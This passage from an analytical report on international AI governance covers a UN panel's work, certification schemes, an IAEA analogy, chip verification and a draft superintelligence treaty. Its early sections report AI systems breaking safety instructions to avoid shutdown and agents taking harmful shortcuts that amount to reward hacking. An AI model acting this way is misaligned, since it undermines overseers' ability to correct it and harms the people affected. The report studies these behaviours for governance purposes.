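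### Keeping up

A panel may not be able to review the evidence fast enough to keep up with AI. The Preliminary Report cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length increases three to eight times in a year. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, it would increase more than a thousand times even at the slower rate. The trend may not last that long, but a first draft written at the start of such a cycle would be badly out of date by the end.

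An annual report is also too slow for some events. The panel's example of AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown came from laboratories, and 15 days after the report appeared, Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. The brief followed in under ten weeks. But Oweke notes that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" that it would update.

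For an incident like this, the exchange seems worth making, provided the panel marks which claims are provisional. A quick brief wouldn't help with AI's effects on employment. The Preliminary Report cites a relative employment decline of roughly 15% among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect, and explaining the difference will take years of data. A panel that publishes at two speeds can handle both sorts of question, which neither the IPCC's cycle nor a single yearly report allows.

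But speed also creates what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which governments that wait for good evidence may find it too late to act. This argument can be used to justify acting on weak evidence about any risk, so a panel that makes it needs to be particularly clear about how weak the evidence is. Tucker and colleagues ask for standard terms, like those the IPCC already uses, to show how confident the members are in each finding.

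### Evidence that companies hold

The IPCC can work from published papers because climate scientists publish their measurements. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Preliminary Report, and they design most of the safety tests for their own systems. Government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A panel that synthesises existing research has even less access, since it has no right to see anything unpublished.

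Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of pointing out this weakness and then relying on the same evidence in its benchmark scores and its forecasts of what agents will do. The Preliminary Report partly supports their criticism. Its account of how well recent models find software flaws draws on an announcement by Anthropic, which built one of them, and an article by Mozilla, which used that model to repair its browser. Mozilla's count of repairs is a useful check because Mozilla didn't build the model. But the panel doesn't explain how it weighed a developer's claims against anyone else's.

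Suleyman and colleagues proposed that a panel get information from companies by winning their trust. This might improve the information, but companies could stop sharing it if they disliked the findings, so the panel would have reason to avoid annoying them. Company employees who sat on a panel would know what goes on inside the laboratories, but their employers might also stop them from telling the other members.

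The brief on Hugging Face is better supported, because both companies had disclosed what happened and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had investigated independently. But outsiders could examine the incident only because they knew about it. For four weeks after OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach, no outside panel could have learned of it from the company's disclosures. A legal duty to report incidents would therefore help a scientific panel more than any change to the panel's rules. The panel itself observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

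### Choosing which risks to assess

A panel that makes no rules still chooses which topics to put before governments. Tucker and colleagues object that the Preliminary Report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives "much thinner treatment" to the harms and inequalities that existing systems produce. They point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and that the panel never explains how it ranked its topics.

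A rough page count doesn't support the objection as they put it. The sections on human rights, disinformation, children and culture fill about eight of the report's pages. Those on autonomous agents and security fill about four, and they also cover ordinary cyberattacks and AI's energy use. In the executive summary, one paragraph describes abusive imagery, mental health crises and misleading content, and the next, only slightly longer, describes possible catastrophes. News coverage was less balanced, and far more people will have read a news story than the report. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* led with catastrophe, as did Bengio's remarks at the launch.

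The objection is much stronger about discrimination. The panel writes at length about sexual deepfakes, chatbots that encourage suicidal users, and languages that AI systems handle badly. It gives discriminatory decisions only a few sentences, and no example of an AI system wrongly refusing someone a job or a benefit. This is partly because the panel focuses on general-purpose systems, while narrower systems make many of those decisions. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* points out that the report's case studies use language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. The narrower systems therefore appear mostly in success stories about screening for eye disease or forecasting droughts.

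The 2026 edition of Bengio's report narrowed its scope to risks emerging at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the 2025 edition's separate chapters on bias, privacy and the environment. Of its eight chapters on risks, three cover potentially catastrophic dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The other five cover fake content and crime, manipulation, unreliability, jobs and human autonomy, where harms have begun or could begin without any catastrophe. The report gives a larger share of its space to catastrophic risk than the UN panel does.

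The two reports are not independent, either, because Bengio leads one and helps to lead the other, and the UN panel cites his report for some of its central claims, including the evidence dilemma. When they agree about loss of control, a government should not count that as two separate assessments.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose the Hugging Face incident for its first brief, and why it treated the incident mainly as a failure of alignment. They argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do. In their account, its developers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few norms, so the agents took harmful shortcuts. They also warn against reading the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives, since a language model produces whatever text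 is plausible given its training and its input. They would rather rely on corporate liability, because it does not depend on a contested theory about catastrophe.

The panel had already conceded some of this. In its press release, it named the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and in the brief it explained that words like "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from corporate choices. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel then forgets its own warning, as when it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group. They are right that such language draws attention away from the company. Still, an agent that reaches its goal by a harmful shortcut is misaligned in the panel's sense whoever is to blame, and the explanation based on incentives is close to what the panel means by reward hacking.

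Liability would give OpenAI a reason to be careful, but the panel finds that nobody reliably knows how to keep such agents under control. The panel also warns that a court might struggle to establish what caused the harm or what counts as reasonable care, and that a single company might be unable to pay for a very large loss. These are reasons to want safety research as well as liability.

The panel's next briefs may partly address the complaint about priorities, since it has named child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects, though not discrimination. In July Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish how it selects its priorities and how it makes decisions when members disagree. This would take little effort, and governments or researchers who wanted a brief on discrimination would then know what reasoning they had to argue against.

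## Bodies that set safety standards and certify compliance

The Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues proposed would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Governments would still make most of the laws. A panel can report that a practice is dangerous but can't make anyone stop. This organization could be stronger because states that ignored its standards might lose something they want, such as foreign customers or advanced chips.

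### Standards, help and monitoring

One objective of the Organization is to spread regulation and make it consistent across borders. Few governments have the staff to work out alone which safeguards a frontier model needs, and an agreed standard would save them much of that work. It would also put pressure on governments that have no rules, and spare companies from meeting different rules in every market. Ho and colleagues suggest that such a standard might require developers to use training methods that limit dangerous abilities, assess risks before training or releasing a model, protect it against theft, and watch for new problems after release.

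Poorer states would probably benefit most from help applying the standards. Future rules might limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly. A state might then need a working regulator before it could buy the technology, and the Organization could help it build one.

The other objective, monitoring compliance, becomes important where states are tempted to undercut each other. Ho and colleagues describe a range of options without settling on one:

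- States or companies could report on themselves, as states do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A company might have to register its large training runs, for example.
- The Organization could examine whether each state has adopted the recommended rules, and in some cases whether it enforces them. ICAO works in this way, as do the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets rules for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.
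- Inspectors could look for large data centres and visit them, somewhat as the IAEA does with nuclear plants.

The more intrusive the monitoring, the less likely states are to agree to it. But states sometimes follow a body's standards without belonging to it. Many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) have adopted its rules because they think doing so serves their interests.

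Writing standards internationally is slow. To keep up with the technology, the Organization could work with expert groups that move faster. A few leading states could also deal with urgent risks before a wider membership agrees on lasting rules, but other countries may then be harder to bring in later.

The Organization would also have to keep updating which systems its standards cover. In 2023 Ho and colleagues pointed out that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. A standard that applied only to the newest models would stop covering older ones just as more people gained access to them, even though the older models would be no safer.

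### Certifying states instead of companies

Robert Trager, who worked on the 2023 paper with Ho, was also the lead author of a proposal that year for an International AI Organisation. It relies on jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies that a state's rules and enforcement meet a standard, instead of licensing firms itself. The scheme has five steps:

1. States agree on a minimum standard for how a government should oversee advanced AI.
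2. Each state writes the standard into its own law and gives a national regulator the power to enforce it.
3. The international body audits the state's rules and how well it enforces them. Companies answer only to their national regulator.
4. The body certifies the states that pass.
5. Certified states bar imports that embody AI from uncertified states, and refuse to sell those states inputs such as advanced chips.

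The body itself punishes nobody. Its audit tells other governments whom to trade with, and their decisions give the certificate its value.

Civil aviation is the main precedent. According to Ho and colleagues, states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification. The term "certification" is loose, since ICAO audits how well states oversee safety and leaves each government to decide whose aircraft to admit. Even so, a government that neglects its safety inspectors may find that its airlines can't land abroad, which gives those airlines good reason to complain to it.

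This approach needs far fewer international staff than direct licensing would, and it keeps foreign inspectors away from companies' models. It can also find faults in a state's laws before anything goes wrong. For example, an auditor could have learned from US statutes that no federal law required AI companies to report safety incidents, without knowing about the test that led to the Medicare breach. However, an audit like this is much less likely to find a careless company in a state with good laws.

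The import ban is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. An aeroplane has to land at an airport, where officials can see which country registered it, but an AI service arrives over the internet. Officials also cannot tell by looking at a product, such as a pump, whether the engineer who designed it used an uncertified model.

### A state that fails its audit

Suppose that Veldonia, an invented country, has two companies that train advanced AI. Its law requires them to notify the regulator of large training runs, let outside experts test each model before release, and report serious incidents within three days. The law meets the international standard, but the auditors find that the regulator has nine employees, has never delayed a release, and received its latest incident report four months after the incident. They refuse to certify Veldonia and offer to help it train more staff within a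 year. Veldonia's ministers decline because they believe lax enforcement is worth $3 billion a year to the country's AI industry.

Veldonia earns $20 billion a year from exporting AI services and goods that depend on them. If certified states buy 70% of these exports and then stop, Veldonia loses $14 billion a year, far more than the $3 billion it keeps by not enforcing its law, so it would do much better to enforce it. If they buy only 10%, it loses $2 billion and has no reason to change. The loss equals the $3 billion when certified states buy 15%.

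The calculation so far assumes that auditors always notice lax enforcement. If they notice it with probability *p*, Veldonia's expected loss in the 70% case is *p* × $14 billion, and enforcing the law pays once *p* exceeds 3/14, or about 21%. If certified states buy 30% of the exports, the possible loss falls to $6 billion and *p* must exceed one half. As in the prisoner's dilemma above, a heavier penalty makes up for poorer detection, so a large group of certified states can rely on weaker auditors than a small group can.

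Losing access to chips would hurt Veldonia more slowly. Its companies could keep using the chips they had, but would find it increasingly hard to train models that compete with foreign ones.

Even if one of the two companies has always tested its models carefully, it loses its customers because the certificate depends on the state. This is unfair to the company, but it also gives a responsible firm a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator. The other company might respond by publishing its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. People in certified states could then download the model for free, and an import ban would do little to stop them. Certification has the most power over companies that openly sell services to foreign customers.

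### An IAEA and a non-proliferation treaty for AI

Belfield (2024), a Cambridge researcher, proposes a more intrusive scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It starts with national rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Developers would notify their government before such a training run and protect the model against theft. Data centres would report how customers use their chips, and outsiders would test the model before release. Developers might eventually need regulators' approval for both the training run and the release.

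An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. Like the IAEA, it would have a dual mandate. It would develop safety standards and check that states and companies followed them, while also promoting research and sharing the benefits of AI. Belfield says the Agency would differ from Trager's organisation mainly in that it would monitor individual companies and their facilities, and might inspect them itself. He sees the two designs as points on a spectrum.

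A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would back the Agency. Only states whose national regime the Agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. Governments would build up to this in stages. They would register every such chip under a unique identity, then record who held it and carry out random audits. Later they might require built-in security features. No comparable treaty backs the standards for aviation, shipping and money laundering.

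| Design | What the body would examine | Precedents | What a state could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Left open, from self-reports to data centres | ICAO, IAEA, FATF | Possibly access to AI, chips and markets |
| International AI Organisation | A state's rules and enforcement | ICAO, IMO, FATF | Export markets and inputs such as chips |
| International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement | Companies and facilities, as well as national regimes | IAEA and NPT | Imports of the most advanced chips |

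Although the precedents differ, the International AI Organisation and the International AI Agency would both rely partly on withholding chips. The choice between them depends mainly on who should examine the companies. Trager's scheme leaves this to national regulators, an arrangement that states will accept more easily. Belfield's scheme guards better against a regulator that favours its own industry.

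Belfield expects the process to take years or decades and thinks it could begin modestly. The IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. By 2024 the agency had 178 member states and carried out intrusive inspections. An AI agency could likewise begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and later try out audits of data centres.

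His starting point looks weaker now than when he wrote. In September 2024 he could describe frontier AI regulation as government policy in the United States, China, the European Union and Britain. Two years later the United States still lacked even a federal requirement to report incidents. An agency that harmonises national rules can do little about the country with the most companies to regulate if that country has few rules.

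### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison works best for the equipment needed to train a frontier model. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often object that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of its training. If past trends continue, he estimates, a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Only five to ten companies would need monitoring. The supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the goods that nuclear exporters control.

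All this assumes that progress continues to depend on ever larger training runs. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms replaced computing power, or if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites.

The comparison fails for the model itself because its weights, unlike plutonium, can be duplicated. A thief can take a perfect copy, leave the original in place, and make as many further copies as they like. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which would probably be enough to keep out criminal hacking groups. A single theft could therefore give a state a model that the chip agreement was supposed to keep from it. The state would still need chips to run the model, but generally far fewer than to train one.

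AI also differs from nuclear technology in who owns it. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years, so they could open their own facilities to inspectors, but private companies own the leading AI models and most of the data centres. An AI treaty would bind only states, so each state would need national laws to make its companies cooperate. Trager's scheme handles this better than a close copy of the IAEA would, because it begins with those laws.

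There is also no agreed dangerous quantity of AI. IAEA inspectors use a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, and it changes little from year to year. A compute threshold can't be as stable. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Cheaper chips account for some of that fall, but better algorithms also reduce the number of operations, so a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations will eventually need fewer.

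Belfield expects governments to raise the computing-power threshold over time so that it still affects only a few of the largest systems, but they would have to lower it to keep covering models as dangerous as today's. Thresholds based on a model's abilities would be better, but Belfield notes that developers often discover those abilities only after training the model, or even after releasing it. Regulators can measure computing power beforehand, and it may still be the best available sign of which models to test.

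Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that although the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a popular model, most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the idea's limits. Common criticisms are that the IAEA has trouble with enforcement, that AI is developing quickly, and that there is no agreement on AI's dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Some researchers instead expect a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge.

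Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear comparison is often useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence and stability, shows which policies have failed, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not show that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would work. Hatz also reviewed only works that examine a nuclear case or theory in some depth and draw lessons from it, leaving out those that merely discuss the analogy, so her sample probably overrepresents authors sympathetic to the comparison.

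One failure Hatz describes is a serious warning for Belfield's chip agreement. Soon after the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which states would surrender nuclear technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. One work she reviews concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and argues that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb.

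A Secure Chips Agreement would build on American export controls directed at China. Chinese leaders could easily see it as another Baruch Plan, with a rival deciding who may have the essential technology. Certification would look fairer if any state could qualify by meeting a published standard and the auditors came from many countries. China already has safety rules, so on paper it might qualify more easily than the United States.

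### What governments and companies have endorsed

Governments have so far built only the early parts of such a system. In Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The ten were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The British and American institutes also agreed to exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test. Belfield thinks standards could develop from this work. If the institutes agreed on how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and each government then wrote that method into its rules, it would in effect be an international standard.

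The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which no longer includes the word "safety". It helps its members agree on methods but gives them no power over companies.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in September 2026. It calls for mandatory testing by companies and a new international institution. Its third demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It says they should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.

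The Call proposes an institution without enforcement powers. It directs its demand for mandatory testing at companies, but none of the leaders promises a law requiring them to test. The institution could call a meeting when a model became too capable, but the Call does not say what the meeting could decide. This is reasonable for a request to begin negotiations, since 20 governments would probably not have agreed on sanctions in advance. Sharing incident reports may be the most practical demand, because governments can start without waiting for a new institution.

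Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together at the Élysée Palace. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September statement among the efforts it builds on. Unlike that statement, it has companies among its signatories, and they made commitments of their own under three headings. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, describes these in some detail.

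Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, drawing on the work of the institutes' network. The tests would concentrate on cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and loss of control, but discrimination is not among the risks singled out. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, which could make companies' claims much easier to compare.

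The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and to consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on them. Governments also plan confidential channels where whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. OpenAI signed the Paris Call two months after it finally told Australia about the Medicare breach. The call's promise of better alerts would have been stronger with a deadline.

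Developers of advanced models agreed to disclose known risks, give independent experts access, strengthen their internal oversight and provide ways to shut their models down. Policymakers agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Clearer liability could have more effect than anything else in the declaration, because a court can order a company to pay. But clarifying liability requires changes to national law, which the policymakers have yet to make.

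According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain had signed the declaration by 10 November. Ten companies had also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The United States sent its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

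Every signatory state except France had also backed the September call. The other 15 countries behind that call are not on ABC Color's list of heads of state and government who took part in the Paris meeting, so their missing signatures may not mean they disagreed. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part but had not signed. Libnanews (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might choose different ways of monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of his country's institute and said he would make AI a leading subject of its G20 presidency in 2027.

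The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. This seems to overstate its novelty, since sixteen AI companies had already promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish policies on dangerous capabilities, and the Paris Call itself mentions the Seoul commitments. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the new declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews adds that the Élysée's communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions. France had earlier considered something much stronger. Belfield reports that before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, the summit's head, Anne Bouverot, called for a World AI Organization that would define binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

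In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a different kind of standards body, led by the United States. Such a body could be close to the leading companies and might start work sooner than one that needed a treaty. But other states would have the same reason to distrust it as the Soviet Union had to distrust the Baruch Plan. Critics also objected that the proposal includes no plan for models found to be dangerous. This is a serious gap, because testing does little for safety if a company can release its model whatever the result.

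One possible answer, from Belfield's national rules, is to let a regulator require more tests or stronger safeguards and refuse permission to release the model until it is satisfied. An international body could make that power part of its standard, so that a state would fail its audit if its regulator could not block a dangerous release. Control over releases would not have prevented the Medicare breach, which happened during an internal test, so the standard would also have to cover what companies do with their models before release.

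## Verification, and treaties that would cap or stop development

If the United States and China agreed to limit their most capable AI systems, each would want proof that the other was complying. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a high chance of detection made up for a mild penalty. A ban on superintelligence leaves less room for error, because its supporters believe that one successful violation could cause human extinction.

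Most verification plans focus on the chips used for training, because these are much harder to copy or hide than software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: tracking newly made chips, finding existing ones, and making sure nobody uses known chips for forbidden purposes. It assesses only technical feasibility, not the legal and political obstacles.

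### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few sites could register each chip and track it to a declared data centre. They would miss chips stolen in transit. They might one day miss a secret factory too, although Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips is still too large and complex to build covertly.

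Existing chips are harder to track because millions have already left the factory. Sales records show who bought many of them. Epoch AI, a research group whose counts Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch located buildings that hold 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources.

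A government that can demand sales records and question distributors would do much better inside its own borders, but it would still have to deal with smuggling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s, which are widely used Nvidia chips, into China (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

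Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, because the buildings need conspicuous cooling equipment and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable down to about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Below that, a data centre looks increasingly like any other building. Electricity records can expose a data centre disguised as something else, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that no chips are hidden there. Satellite images and electricity records can't show what the chips are computing.

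### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors could ask a developer for its training records, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved during the run. They could then rerun parts of the training to check whether the results match. This would expose a false account of a declared run, but a company could hand over accurate records of a permitted run and hide a forbidden one.

Inspectors therefore also need to know whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. In a working paper led by the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways to find out:

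- Security features built into the chips could log their activity. This would give the most detailed view, but inspectors would have to trust the chips' suppliers, and owners might have to replace older chips.
- Devices on the network cables could intercept the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work. Owners could fit some versions to existing hardware.
- Sensors could measure power use, from which inspectors would estimate the total amount of computation. The declared runs should add up to that total.

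Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round all of these until engineers have developed and tested them much further. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement that checks traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world. One checkpoint could then cover a whole cluster of chips, though inspectors would have to infer from the traffic what had happened inside.

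Some checks reveal very little about a company's work, which should make them easier to accept. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return the answer in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow network cables, because training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. If no other method works, inspectors can have the chips switched off and monitor them to make sure they stay off.

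### Interviews and whistle-blowers

Interviews, whistle-blower programmes and intelligence work need no new technology, so states could start with them. They could also uncover projects that satellites could not detect. But Baker and colleagues point out that these methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, from search warrants to automated reviews of a company's code. It suggests paying whistle-blowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant's family might also need asylum. Permanent inspectors could work inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant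 since 1978.

The number of interviews would be manageable, because probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. But a researcher is unlikely to reveal a secret government project with an official of that government in the room.

Small experiments are the largest gap in verification. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. But as AI systems take over more of the research, the project may need fewer people,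 which would leave fewer potential whistle-blowers.

### Estimating the size of a training run

To enforce a compute threshold, an inspector has to estimate how many operations a training run used. This means multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can do in a second, the fraction of that speed the run achieves in practice (its utilisation) and the number of seconds it lasts. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

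10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This total is about 1.5 times the computation used to train GPT-4. It depends on utilisation, which is hard to observe from outside. The same chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 20% utilisation and 4.7 × 10²⁵ at 60%. All three totals exceed a limit of 10²⁵, but a company near the limit could plausibly dispute an inspector's estimate.

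A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continues, a model that now takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched with about 1.0 × 10²⁵ after one year and 3.5 × 10²⁴ after two. The limit of 10²⁵ would then no longer cover an equally dangerous model.

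As the computation required falls, the model also becomes easier to hide. In the example, the company starts with 10,000 chips, about the smallest number that satellites detect reliably. Two years later it could do the job in the same 90 days with about 1,100 chips, and after four years with about 120.

Regulators could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to monitor many more organisations. They would also have little warning of a sudden advance like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A cap on computation therefore probably can't last long unless states also restrict research.

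### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. It would halt the advance of general-purpose AI until experts had a record of solving the problem of control, which could take decades. Companies could keep running the models they already had. New training would fall under these rules:

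| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with code and data; approved techniques only; written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The limits are strict. The 90-day run in the example would exceed the main limit by a factor of 31, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because they expect methods to improve somewhat despite the ban.

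To slow that progress, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts research into better AI chips and ways to spread training over many small sites. States could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

The treaty would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be monitored in declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The table below shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the main limit, and when Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to have them under control. They assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which lets each chip do about twice as many operations a second as in the example above.

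| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Value of satellite and aerial images | Expected date of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | High | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | High | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Some | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | None | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | None | Within 2 years |

The draft is inconsistent about the smallest clusters. Its main text gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate all clusters larger than 16 H100s, while an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100. The longer period seems more realistic, but a cluster of 100 could reach the limit several times in two years.

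The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which might later admit other members. A technical body under the Council would track chips, approve training runs and propose changes to the limits. If a state suspected a violation, it could ask the other side for an explanation within five days and then request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

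But the Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, which gives the inspected state no right of refusal, but no member has ever used its challenge inspections. Under the AI draft, each power would probably treat the other's veto as a sign of guilt and rely on its own intelligence agencies instead.

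A proven violation could bring sanctions, tighter monitoring or the loss of AI hardware. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These could also target states that never joined. A member leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

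Hatz describes a related proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. The draft goes further, since its members would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation. A nuclear-armed state might not keep that promise after missiles hit one of its data centres. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against its own attack.

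### The case for a ban

Support for a ban has grown beyond specialists. Signatories of the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion for an international ban. He reported that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada had warned of extinction and called for binding limits, up to and including a ban.

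Other campaigners ask for narrower measures. After 22 leaders issued their statement on frontier AI in September, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called on every country to license AI companies and make executives criminally liable for serious harm. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. States could adopt these measures without waiting for a treaty, but they would then face the old problem of acting before their rivals.

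The argument for an international ban depends on three premises:

1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system.
2. Whoever won a race to build one would be no safer than the losers.
3. States can verify a ban well enough to rely on it.

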